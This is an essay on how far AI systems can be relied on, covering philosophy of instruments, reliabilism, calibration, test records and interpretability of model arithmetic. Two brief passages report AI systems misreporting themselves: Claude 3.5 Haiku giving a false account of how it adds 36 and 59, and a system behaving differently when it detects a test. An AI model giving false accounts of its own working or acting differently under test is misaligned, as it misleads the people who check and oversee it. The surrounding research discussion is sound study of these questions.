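# What kind of instrument an AI system is, and how far its answers can be relied on

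## What does it mean to ask what kind of instrument an AI system is?

An instrument is an artifact that people use to find something out. It may work by a physical process, as a thermometer does, or by a procedure, as a computer simulation does. Many people now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems this way, especially products built on large language models. These models are programs that learn statistical patterns from large collections of text and produce new text in reply to a request. People disagree about what kind of thing such a system is. Engineers, journalists and philosophers call it a calculator, an information processor, a simulator, a tool or an agent, and each name suggests a different reason for believing its output.

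Five sources older than AI can help answer an ordinary question such as how hot Seville gets in July, and people have different reasons to trust or doubt each one. A thermometer on a wall there reads 37 °C one afternoon. Believing the reading means trusting that the liquid in the tube expands regularly with heat and that the maker marked the scale correctly; the obvious doubt is whether the sun has reached the bulb. A pocket calculator can average the month's thirty-one daily highs. People can believe its result because its circuits carry out a correct rule of arithmetic, and it goes wrong mostly when someone types a wrong figure. A weather simulation starts from measured conditions and applies the equations of the atmosphere step by step. Believing it means trusting the equations, the data and the program together, and a process too small for its grid can spoil the result. A library catalogue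 gives the shelf mark of a volume of Spanish weather records, and the catalogue may be perfect even if the volume is full of errors. A climatologist gives a figure and stands behind it. People believe her because she has the training and a reputation to lose, and they doubt her when she strays outside her field or has a motive to slant the answer.

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, separates instruments that exploit physical causes, such as the mercury thermometer, from instruments that carry out a theoretically informed procedure, such as a simulation, and sets human experts apart from both. Duede argues that belief in the reliability of deep learning, the technique behind language models, cannot be reduced to any of these cases. A chatbot's answer about Seville shows why someone might agree. The answer is a fluent sentence, like the climatologist's. A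 computation produced it, as with the calculator, and much of what shaped that computation is text that other people wrote, like the book on the library shelf. Asking what kind of instrument the chatbot is means asking which reasons for believing or doubting these older sources also apply to it.

### How an artifact gets its kind

Philosophers disagree about what makes an artifact the kind of thing it is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* surveys several accounts. Karen Neander bases function on intention, so an object has a function as soon as a designer selects it for some effect. Ruth Millikan gives more weight to history, so a can opener is for opening cans because people kept reproducing earlier ones that did. Beth Preston adds the role an object plays in a system of use, so a dinner plate can function as a saucer under a potted plant. Amie Thomasson includes norms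 for how people treat an object. Sponges and paper towels both wipe up spills, but people are expected to rinse the sponge and throw the towel away.

People draw practical conclusions about how to treat an AI system from what they call it. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026), a set of guidelines for policymaking, likens a language model to a calculator that returns a plausible continuation of a text instead of an exact number. It infers that undisclosed use is not plagiarism, since the output has no author. What counts as a fault also depends on the kind of instrument. A fluent but false sentence is a serious malfunction in a product sold to answer questions, but not in a program whose job is to continue text plausibly.

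*AI as an Epistemic Technology* (Alvarado, 2022) argues that AI is first and foremost an epistemic technology, one that people design to enhance their capacities as knowers. The published version explains this in terms of context, content and operation. Developers make AI for contexts such as inquiry, to work on content such as data, through operations such as prediction and analysis. Being useful to inquiry is not enough to make something an epistemic technology, because a coffee maker that keeps a researcher awake would then count as one. Alvarado also distinguishes an artifact's purpose from how it works and from the wider activity it serves. A carburettor's purpose is to mix fuel and oxygen, which it does by moving valves, and this enables an engine to run.

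A model that produces falsehoods is still an epistemic technology, just as a broken corkscrew is still a corkscrew. The classification is therefore no reason to believe a model's output, though it does limit what kind of confidence could be appropriate. In a companion paper, *What kind of trust does AI deserve, if any?*, Alvarado allows only trust in a system's capacity to provide information, and leaves open whether AI has earned even that.

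The definition fits a program that classifies X-rays better than it fits a general assistant. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes among the tasks of general-purpose AI producing images, video and audio, and performing actions on a computer. Some of these tasks, such as writing a birthday poem or booking a train, are not inquiry. Alvarado could reply that the underlying operation is still prediction from data, which is true, but then the definition describes how a product works more closely than what it is for.

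### How developers build and deploy a language model

In *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), the psychologist Zhicheng Lin organises the technical essentials around four distinctions: between the training objective and the deployed system, between the learned distribution and a particular sample, among three kinds of memory, and between competence and agency.

Developers begin with a base model, a program that takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training computes a penalty, the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.1 if the model gave that token 90%, and 4.6 if it gave it 1%. Training makes many small adjustments to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its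 output, to reduce the average penalty over an enormous body of text. The developers then freeze the weights, so ordinary use does not change them.

The model has learned a probability distribution, and the reader sees a sample from it. Suppose that after the words "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in" a model gives 60% to 1932, which is correct, 30% to 1931 and 10% to 1933. (The figures are invented and treat each year as one token.) A program that always takes the most likely token prints 1932 every time. A program that draws in proportion to the probabilities prints a wrong year four times in ten. The "temperature" setting changes the probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares each one and rescales the results to add up to one, which raises 1932 to 78%. So the same model can answer the same question correctly every time or only six times in ten, depending on a setting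 that most users never see.

Few products use a raw base model. In post-training, developers train it further on examples of instructions with good responses, and on rewards derived from people's preferences between answers. Both procedures change the weights that hold the model's knowledge, so Lin rejects the common view of post-training as a thin, removable filter over a neutral core. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes improvements since January 2025 increasingly to post-training and to extra computing power when the model is used, rather than to larger models alone.

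The deployed system is the product around the model: standing instructions, an interface, filters, search, and other programs that the model can call. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, is censored partly by the deployed system and partly in the weights. Its official app runs filters on the company's servers that interrupt or overwrite replies on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Independent groups have retrained or edited the weights to produce versions that answer questions on such subjects. A person using the app sees only a refusal, whether it came from the filters or the weights.

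Memory has layers too. The weights hold a lossy compression of the training text. The context holds the text the product gives the model for the current reply, including the conversation so far, up to a maximum length. The product copies parts of external stores, such as user profiles and document databases, into the context. A correct date in an answer could come from any of these layers, and each can fail differently. The weights may hold a detail imprecisely, the context may no longer include the relevant passage, and a database record may be out of date.

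Competence is distinct from agency, since a system may translate or diagnose well without having beliefs, desires or intentions. Lin would use such words only for carefully specified functional roles. Lin also makes the stronger claim that present models lack human-like understanding and consciousness, but the distinction between competence and agency does not depend on it.

"It is just autocomplete" describes how the model produces text but leaves out the rest of the system, which can make its answers more accurate. GeneGPT, an older research system, connected Codex, a code-writing model, to the databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information. Given a question about a gene, the model writes a database query token by token, the surrounding program runs the query and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. Everything the model does is next-token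 prediction, yet GeneGPT scored 0.83 on GeneTuring, a set of genetics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. That comparison includes several models, so the tools may not explain the whole gap. FreshQA, another question-answering test, offers a cleaner comparison because the model stayed the same. Adding retrieved material to GPT-4's prompt improved its accuracy on that test by 32.6 to 49.0%.

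People who repeat the slogan confuse the training objective with the deployed system. Anyone who cites one bad reply as proof of it also confuses a sample with the distribution, since another draw or another setting might have produced a good reply. Lin finds both confusions in one psychology association's guidance for its authors.

### Reliability, reliance, trust and opacity

Reliability is how often a process gives correct results under stated conditions. A claim about reliability covers only those conditions. For example, a thermometer shown to be accurate to within half a degree in the shade may not be that accurate in full sun.

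A person relies on a thing by acting or believing on the assumption that it will work, without having to be certain that it will. The philosopher Richard Holton, whose account appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, says that a person need only plan on something happening to rely on it. A person can therefore rely on an unreliable thing, or decline to rely on a reliable one.

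Trust is reliance plus something else, though people have long disagreed about what. On one influential view, the difference is that trust can be betrayed. An alarm clock that breaks can disappoint its owner but not betray her. Alberto Giubilini, writing on an Oxford ethics blog, borrows an example from Holton in which a climber may think a rope and a companion's outstretched hand equally dependable, but only the companion can let the climber down in the moral sense. Giubilini concludes that tools can be more or less reliable but not more or less trustworthy, so whether anyone can trust AI depends on whether it is just a tool.

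Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know every element of it that bears on whether the result is justified. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) starts from this definition. Under it, opacity depends on the person as well as the process, so the same device may be more opaque to its user than to its engineer. Access to the parts is not enough to remove opacity. Duede points out that anyone with a neural network's weights can inspect every number and still be unable to say how the numbers together produce a particular output.

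### Whether the kind matters if the system works

A practical reader may object that all this sorting is pointless, because users can rely on any system that gives right answers often enough. Medicine seems to offer a precedent. *AI as an Epistemic Technology* quotes Alex John London, who notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Durán defends a more careful version of this view, that a high rate of accurate outputs indicates that an algorithm is reliable even when nobody can follow its steps.

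Alvarado replies to London that whether the precedent holds depends on who is asking. A patient may accept a pill because of its record, but a doctor who consults a radiologist expects reasons. Humphreys worries about serious errors that are too rare to change a system's average performance. If a face-recognition program with an excellent record placed one innocent person at the scene of a crime, Humphreys would stop calling it reliable. Durán would still call it reliable, but finds the challenge compelling enough to add conditions for reliability beyond the count of successes.

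The record also depends on the configuration tested. GeneGPT's score is for a model with a database attached, so a user can learn little from it about the same model without one. The objector can accept this and ask for a separate record for each configuration and each sort of question. If such records existed and covered the cases that matter, there would be much less reason to ask about kinds. We need the candidate kinds to help determine how far such records are possible for systems that take almost any question and change every few months.

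### The candidate answers

- A calculator carries out a procedure on what the user enters, so belief in its result rests on the procedure and the input.
- An information processor takes in, transforms and passes on information, so its output can be no better than its sources and what survives the processing.
- A simulator produces the behaviour of many possible speakers or processes, so a reply shows what one of them might plausibly write.
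- A tool extends what a person can do and leaves the aims with that person.
- An agent chooses actions in pursuit of an outcome and adjusts them to what happens, so a user needs to know which outcome.
- A speaker gives testimony, telling someone that something is so and answering for it.
- A measuring instrument gives readings that people can compare with known standards and correct.

One system can belong to several of these kinds, just as a plate used under a plant is still a plate. Some writers use terms that combine kinds. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, defines an "agentic tool" as a system that pursues specified goals with some autonomy while its objectives and limits remain grounded in human design.

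The mixture also depends on how the system is configured. A language model without tools answers the question about Seville from what its weights retain of the training text. With search and a calculator, the product can fetch the official daily figures and average them, so its answer depends partly on the quality of the records and partly on correct arithmetic. If the owner also lets it cancel a hotel booking whenever the forecast passes 40 °C, the system takes actions as well as answering questions, even though its weights are the same.

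## What justifies relying on any instrument?

People usually consult an instrument because they have no easier way to find the answer. A nurse who reads a thermometer does not measure the temperature again by another method, so her reason for believing the reading has to come from what she, or someone she relies on, knows about thermometers. Duede asks what could give scientists a similar reason to believe the output of a deep learning model. The question matters only where they cannot check the output separately. If a model picks out galaxies in photographs, astronomers can check its selections by looking at the photographs, without knowing how the model works.

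Duede accepts that scientists can have good grounds for relying on these models, but he denies that these are the same grounds people have for relying on physical instruments, computational procedures or human experts. He also denies that a good test record is enough by itself.

### Physical instruments, procedures and experts

A Geiger counter contains a gas with an electric field across it. Radiation passing through the gas frees an electron, which the field drives into other atoms, freeing more electrons. This cascade produces a charge that the device can register, and at a high enough voltage the laws of physics guarantee that it happens. Duede calls such instruments physically mediated, meaning that a causal process connects the reading to the thing measured. People rely on the reading because they have good reason to believe that this process exists.

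People can rely on an instrument without understanding how it works. Early users of the mercury thermometer knew only that the mercury's expansion tracked temperature closely. Alchemists tested for acids with litmus centuries before anyone had the concept of pH. Galileo kept improving his telescopes although the optics of his day could not explain refraction. These instruments were all opaque to their users in Humphreys's sense. But users could find out by trial under which conditions an instrument worked, and it kept working under those conditions because the physics stayed the same.

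A numerical simulation of a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another, advances the motion in small steps of time because the equations have no general solution that can be written as a formula. The stepping methods it uses have been justified by mathematicians. Duede calls such instruments theoretically mediated. Their users rely on the known principles that the equations describe pendulums and that the stepping method approximates the equations. A program that guessed positions at random might occasionally be right, but nobody would have a reason to believe it.

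Humphreys thought simulation raised a new philosophical problem, because no person can check all the steps in a run. Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss replied that people can still inspect the equations and the method of solving them. Duede largely agrees with them. In principle, a patient person could do the whole calculation with pen and paper and would know the reason for every step.

Experts are reliable because they have good reasons for what they claim. A physicist may believe a theorem without being able to follow its proof, because a respected mathematician wrote the proof and reviewers accepted it. But the mathematician's reputation is only a sign that a good proof exists, so for the physicist's belief to be justified, someone the physicist relies on must have examined the proof itself.

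### Why deep learning fits none of these categories

A trained model is a mathematical function that turns numbers encoding an input into numbers encoding an output through layers of simple arithmetic. The electrons moving through the computer's circuits matter only because they carry out that arithmetic. Duede concludes that the model's reliability does not come from a physical process like the one in a thermometer.

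Duede's conclusion holds, but a model's lack of uniformity supports it better than the absence of a causal link does. A model's output is sometimes causally linked to the world. Light from a patient's retina, for example, fixes the pixel values in a photograph, and those values fix what a diagnostic model prints. But the model lacks the uniformity of a physical law. Mercury expands regularly, so a few trials show how a thermometer will behave at temperatures nobody tried, whereas a learned function may give quite different outputs for two similar photographs. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) connects the opacity of machine learning with an older debate about instruments such as microscopes, which suggests that the problem may not be so new.

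Deep learning looks more like a computational procedure. The philosopher Kathleen Creel separates three things a person might know about a program: what it did in a particular run, which high-level rules it follows, and how the code implements those rules. Engineers can record every operation in a run of a deep learning model, but they generally do not know what rules training has produced, or whether there are any that a person could state. People wrote the pendulum program from principles they already knew, so they also knew where those principles would stop applying, but nobody has that knowledge of a function produced by training.

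As for experts, Duede supposes for the sake of argument that models have reasons, but replies that nobody can evaluate them. A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's output. It estimates how the output would change if the input changed a little, and researchers have to guess from it what the model is responding to. By contrast, people can assess a mathematician's proof without estimating how she would have answered a slightly different question.

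Duede was writing about models that classify and predict. A language model can also write out reasons in plain words, which seems to bring it closer to the expert. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) contrasts today's research agents with DENDRAL, an early AI program whose users could inspect every step of its reasoning. It finds that how the new agents reach conclusions is largely closed to scrutiny. A model's written reasons help most when a reader can check them without knowing where they came from. If a model writes a proof and a mathematician finds no fault in it, she has good grounds for believing the theorem, but she is relying on the proof and hardly at all on the model.

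### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a tester draws 300 questions at random from those that users ask, and a system answers all of them correctly. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and at any higher error rate the chance would be smaller. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, if a system makes no mistakes, the upper limit on its error rate at this confidence level is three divided by the number of tests, so showing that errors occur less than once in 10,000 answers takes about 30,000 tests without a mistake.

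This calculation covers only questions from the same source as the test. Suppose that one question in a thousand concerns villages that have changed their names, and that the system always gets these wrong. A random sample of 300 questions has a 74% chance of including none of them. The tester's limit of 1% is still correct, because such questions are rare among users as a whole. But a local historian who asks mostly about such villages will get mostly wrong answers, even if the system made no errors on the test.

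Duede gives two reasons why scientists cannot base their confidence on such a record alone. Much real data has fat tails, meaning that extreme cases occur much more often than in a bell curve, and even a large test set will miss many of them. Training can also produce many different models that do equally well on the test, and scientists can't tell from the scores which will remain reliable in use.

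The evidence for the second reason comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained the same image classifier fifty times, changing only the random numbers that training starts from. On the standard test, the fifty versions were practically indistinguishable, averaging 75.9% correct with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A larger classifier, trained on far more images, averaged 55.5% on the pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Its versions were still not interchangeable, because their standard deviation was 1.9 points on low-contrast images, compared with 0.1 on the standard test.

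Developers have since found ways to learn more from a test than the number of failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each test question was to produce some unwanted behaviour from the model, even if it did not do so in the test. The highest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of questions, which allowed them to forecast rare behaviours among up to a thousand times as many questions as they had tested. The forecasts still depend on the source of the questions. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that they tend to be too low when real use includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacks, as with the renamed villages.

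### Computational reliabilism

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) give the main reply to worries about opacity, arguing that people can have good grounds for believing the result of a process they cannot follow, provided the process is reliable. They call this computational reliabilism and adapt it from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who illustrated the general idea with an espresso machine. A reliable machine that makes a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow, whether or not the drinker knows how it works, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is luck.

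Unlike Goldman, who did not require the believer to know that the process is reliable, Durán and Formanek require scientists to give reasons for thinking it is, and to defend those reasons in turn. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated may start from a random arrangement of households. Its results are worthless if the random number generator is faulty, so scientists also need reasons to trust the generator. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

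For simulations, they describe four sources of such reasons. The first is verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares the results with measurements. The second is robustness analysis, which checks whether differently built models agree, as when epidemiologists compared a simulation of individual Italians with one that modelled whole populations. The third is the record of which methods have worked and which have failed. The fourth is expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own.

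In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the account to machine learning. He now speaks of three types of reliability indicators. The first covers technical performance, such as accuracy and tolerance of new conditions. The second covers how well the developers have built relevant scientific concepts and theories into the system. The third covers what a community does with the results, including debate, replication and trials. He compares these indicators to the reasons for believing what a microscope shows: its makers applied the laws of optics, its users know what they are looking for, and other scientists can dispute the users' reports.

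For Durán, reliability requires more than a high score. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals by their faces, and Durán puts its accuracy at about 95%. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the network had not simply memorised the photographs. Durán still calls the network unreliable because nothing in it represented what makes someone a criminal, which depends on laws and social conditions as well as on what the person did. This requirement puts him closer to Duede than readers might expect from the word "reliabilism".

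The indicators fit simulations better than they fit language models. Engineers can verify that a language model's software multiplies its numbers correctly, but they have no equation for true answers to check its output against. Agreement between models is persuasive only if the models differ enough, and two chatbots that learned from much the same web pages may share a mistake. Also, nobody wrote a theory of medicine or history into the weights. The reliabilist therefore has to rely mostly on testing the chatbot and on people's experience of using it.

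That experience may not carry over from one place to another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched local doctors' best judgement. Durán concludes that an algorithm may be reliable only locally.

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, add that reliability depends on the user. When a rescue robot's screen shows "door, 100%", a novice may take the door as certain, while a developer who knows the software's weaknesses looks again. The developer's way of forming beliefs from that output can be reliable even if the novice's is not. Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the required rate of true beliefs should rise with the stakes. A map that a police officer uses to find radioactive material has to meet a higher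 standard than most software. The officer also has to know that the map was designed for radiation from solid objects and may miss a contaminated room.

Few officers could work this out for themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it for them. The certifiers would need a description of the system's main parts, the problems its developers foresee and what they have done about them. Schmidt and Blatt draw on Alvarado (2024), who holds in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* that people need some knowledge of a system's inner workings to have an idea of what errors are possible. This is a concession, because reliabilism was supposed to make it unnecessary to look inside, and their version still requires someone to do so.

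### Errors that are rare but serious

Humphreys's objection, that one serious error can outweigh a good average, applies to ordinary software too. Durán's example is the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Its guidance software included parts that had an excellent record on Ariane 4. About 37 seconds into the flight, the software tried to fit a number representing the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't hold a value above 32,767. The number was too large, and the rocket veered off course, broke up and self-destructed.

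Durán answers by separating random errors from systematic ones. If a serious error occurs, people should run the algorithm again under similar conditions. If the same error comes back, it is almost certainly systematic. If it doesn't, it may have been a random error from a reliable system.

How people should respond to a systematic error depends on which indicator failed. If a face-recognition program has proved reliable on uncovered faces but fails when everyone wears a mask, people should suspend their reliance on it for masked faces without giving it up altogether. If the indicator was the wrong one, as with the accuracy score for criminal faces, they should replace it with a better one. Sometimes nobody thought of the relevant indicator. NarxCare, a program that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, flagged a woman as a drug abuser because her pets' prescriptions were in her name.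 For such cases, Durán proposes that doctors and researchers scrutinise critical outputs and overrule the program where necessary. He concedes that his conditions will probably not cover every case.

The rerun test works poorly for language models. The model in the earlier example gives 1931 as the opening year of the Sydney Harbour Bridge 30% of the time. After it makes this mistake once, a second run has only a 30% chance of repeating it, so someone using the test will usually attribute the error to bad luck. But the tendency is fixed in the model and will produce the same mistake for other users.

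Durán's conditions tell people how to revise their judgement after a serious error, but Humphreys worries about the person affected by the first one. To prevent that error, someone would have had to know in advance that masks or pets' prescriptions mattered. Transparency does not guarantee that such errors will be prevented either. Ariane 5's engineers could read every line of the code, and Durán notes that a formal check of the reused part would have found the fault, but they did not check it adequately against the new rocket's flight path.

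### Instrument calibration and models that change

Calibration lets users correct an instrument's errors before relying on its readings. Suppose a thermometer reads 1 °C in melting ice and 99 °C in boiling water at sea level. Its 98 marked degrees cover 100 real ones, so its owner can subtract 1 from any reading and multiply the result by 100/98. A reading of 37 °C becomes about 36.7 °C.

This works on three assumptions. The thermometer must behave tomorrow as it does today. The owner must have standards whose true values are known, here the melting and boiling points of water. And the readings to be corrected must lie in a range where the instrument behaves regularly, because the owner tests only two temperatures and infers the rest. Duede remarks that experiments calibrate some physical instruments but that deep learning models are mathematical functions. Anyone can still calibrate a function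 by comparing its outputs with known answers, provided the same assumptions hold.

A model with frozen weights is in one respect more stable than any thermometer, because its weights do not degrade with age. The product around it is less stable, because the company may change the standing instructions or the search system at any time and may replace the model itself every few months. After a replacement, a test of the old model no longer applies directly to the system in use, though it is still some evidence of how well the company builds models.

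How far one model's test results apply to the next is partly an empirical question. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared language models that differed only in their random starting point, whereas a real replacement usually changes much more. Late in training, the larger models grew more alike in the probabilities they gave to the next word, while the smaller ones diverged early and did not converge again. The models agreed more on frequent words and grammatical words than on rare words and content words. Answers to factual questions often depend on rare names and content words, so old test results are probably least useful for factual questions, where people would most like to have them.

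Answers can be checked against known standards for sums, historical dates and anything else in a trusted record, but not for questions that people put to a system because nobody knows the answer. Scientists can sometimes use their knowledge of the subject instead. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) describes how researchers interpret the confidence scores of AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, using what they already know about stretches of protein that have no fixed shape. Someone asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject has no such knowledge. Checking answers against a standard is also less informative if the system behaves differently when it detects a test.

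The assumption about range causes the most trouble. Temperatures lie on a single scale, so a thermometer that is right at 20 °C and at 40 °C will be nearly right at 30 °C. Because questions don't lie on a scale like this, a chatbot that is right about the climate of Seville and of Madrid may be wrong about a village between them. D'Amour and colleagues found a similar failure in a model that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. They trained ten versions from different random starting points and compared how well the predicted probabilities of two of them matched the actual frequency of disease. The two were nearly identical on the four camera types in the training data but clearly different on a fifth. A clinic that had corrected one version's probabilities for its old cameras could not assume the correction would hold for a new type of camera.

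### Whether looking inside models changes the argument

In 2022 Duede saw no good reason, given the evidence at the time, to believe that networks contain high-level rules that people could understand. The evidence has since changed. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) presents mechanistic interpretability as the study of networks as systems of many mechanisms. Researchers in this field try to work out what algorithms a trained model has learned, and they have traced some of them, including the steps by which language models do simple sums. Duede's claim is therefore now too strong if it means that no such rules exist anywhere in a network.

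To rely on a model as they rely on a simulation, people would have to know the rules that produce the outputs they care about and the conditions under which those rules apply. Finding one mechanism in a model does not show that it produced a given answer. According to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it is often unclear whether to attribute a model's behaviour to single neurons, interactions between layers, the training process or the data. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that interpretability research still has to clarify its basic concepts and refine its methods.

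Progress on a general theory of deep learning would help only to a limited extent. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) say that the obstacle to such a theory is complexity, not opacity, since researchers can record every weight and inspect every training example. Their disagreement with Humphreys is partly about the word "opaque", which he applies to any process too complex for a person to follow. More importantly, the theory they see emerging describes overall statistics and average cases, with little emphasis on worst-case guarantees. A developer might use it to predict how accurate a larger model will be, but could not use it to rule out the single disastrous answer that worries Humphreys.

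Scientists who want to understand nature need more than accurate predictions. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that two models can match a phenomenon's outputs perfectly and yet differ in structure, so even a faithful account of how a model works may not describe how the phenomenon works. Ptolemy's astronomy, for example, predicted the positions of the planets well even though it wrongly placed the earth at the centre. This hardly matters to someone who only wants to know where Mars will be tonight, as long as the predictions stay good.

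Duede's argument therefore still applies to a general-purpose language model as a whole, but it is now weaker for particular computations inside one. He also suggested that experiments on models might become a new kind of justification, unlike those for thermometers, simulations or experts, which looks more plausible now than it did in 2022. If researchers could show which mechanism produces the answers to one kind of question, and could detect when something else had produced an answer, they would know when and how far they could rely on the model for that kind of question, even if the rest of it remained unexplained.

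## Is an AI system a calculator?

People have good reasons for rarely checking a pocket calculator. It has a narrow function, which its maker states. Its circuits carry out a rule of arithmetic that engineers chose and can write down. The same keys produce the same result every time. Its rounding errors are predictable too, because anyone who knows how many decimal places it keeps can work out how large they can be. A calculator that keeps eight places, for example, stores one third as 0.33333333, so multiplying that by three gives 0.99999999.

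Real calculators don't fully meet this ideal. Many simple ones give 20 for 2 + 3 × 4, because they carry out operations in the order they are entered, while scientific ones give 14. Thimbleby (2000) reviewed a typical hand-held model in *Calculators are needlessly bad* and found its design confusing and its documentation inadequate. But once a user learns which rule a calculator follows, she can rely on it to keep following that rule.

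People are also poor at noticing when a calculator goes wrong. *Do you trust your calculator too much*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes an American experiment in which 120 students took a mathematics quiz with calculators that gave wrong answers. One question asked how old a grandmother born in 1942 was in 1994, and the calculator showed 60 instead of 52. Only about one student in five noticed anything wrong. Tom Renner, in *LLMs are a 400-year-long confidence trick*, argues that over centuries of mechanical calculation, people have learned to redo their own work whenever it disagrees with the machine's. If so, calling a chatbot a calculator may lead people to check it too little, unless it shares the properties that make calculators dependable.

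### The "calculator for words"

The programmer Simon Willison compared language models to calculators in *Think of language models like ChatGPT as a “calculator for words”* (2023) to discourage people from using ChatGPT as a search engine. He argued that a model is too small to hold every fact in its training text but is very good at manipulating language. He therefore recommended pasting the necessary facts into the prompt and asking for a summary, a rewrite or an answer based on them. He warned that a model may still make things up, since he had caught both Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard adding invented material to text that should have come entirely from their search results.

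An AI system resembles a calculator in one respect. A calculator's result depends on the figures someone types in, and an AI system's summary depends in much the same way on the text someone supplies. A reader can then compare the summary with that text.

Andy Baio objected that a calculator always gives the same answer to the same input and a language model doesn't, and Willison agreed. Anthony Bucci later objected that a calculator has well-defined uses and well-understood behaviour, while a chatbot has open-ended uses that nobody has specified. Bucci's objection matters more when deciding how far to rely on an answer. Anyone can say what counts as an error in 36 + 59, because it has one right answer, but a report has many acceptable summaries, and nobody has stated which omissions would make one wrong.

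Bucci's objection doesn't apply to arithmetic, where the function is as well defined for a chatbot as for a calculator. Arithmetic is therefore the fairest test of whether a language model works like a calculator.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

A language model learns a method of addition in training rather than being programmed with one, so researchers have to look inside the network to find out what the method is. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company did this with its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered 36 + 59 without writing out any steps.

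To add 36 and 59, the network works along two paths at once. One path estimates the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives something near 92. The other path finds the last digit. It looks up the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, much as a child recalls an addition table. The network then combines the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

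Researchers then asked the model how it got its answer. Its reply described the method people learn at school: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing them. This is one of several cases where a model's account of its own working was false.

Anyone who used the false account to predict errors would look for forgotten carries, but if the two paths combine as described, a mistake is more likely to come from a poor estimate. For example, an estimate of 88 instead of 92 would lead to 85, the nearest number ending in 5.

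The network also uses its entry for 6 + 9 when nobody has asked for a sum. In one academic citation, the entry helped it predict that volume 36 of a journal appeared in 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the entry with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year became 1998. This is good evidence that the entry contributes to the prediction. But the researchers' method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and each prompt takes a few hours of human effort to analyse.

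### Circles, helices and carries

Other researchers have found a similar division of labour in other models. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* reports that some features of a network approximate the size of the answer while others do modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after division. A clock does the same when it shows three o'clock five hours after ten. In 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized models represent numbers as a helix, a curve shaped like a coiled spring. They proposed that the models add by manipulating the helices of two numbers to produce the helix of their sum.

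*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, published in 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire, gives a more detailed account of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model. It reports that the model represents a number as positions on several circles. The number 17 is at 1 on a circle of two positions, at 2 on a circle of five, at 7 on a circle of ten and at 17 on a circle of a hundred. To add 6 and 8, the model adds separately on each circle. On the circle of five, 6 and 8 are at 1 and 3, which add to 4. On the circle of ten, 6 + 8 goes once around and stops at 4. The positions on all the circles together identify 14.

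The same part of the network works out which month comes six months after August. It turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February. When the researchers changed the result on the circles, the model named a different month. But they had to make the circles many times stronger than they naturally are, so this explanation is still incomplete.

Some models also seem to handle each digit separately. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, identified groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. In an example of their method, the model adds 347 and 231 while the researchers replace the activity of its units group with activity recorded during 261 + 512 = 773. Only the last digit changes, so the answer becomes 573 instead of 578. In Llama 3 8B, the swap had exactly the intended effect in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5%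 for the hundreds. The groups help to produce their digits, but they are not self-contained like the circuits of a calculator.

Those additions involved no carrying, a common source of errors. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as it added three ten-digit numbers at a time. Its wrong digits were mostly off by one. To explain this, the researchers propose that the network estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, and rounds it down to get the carry.

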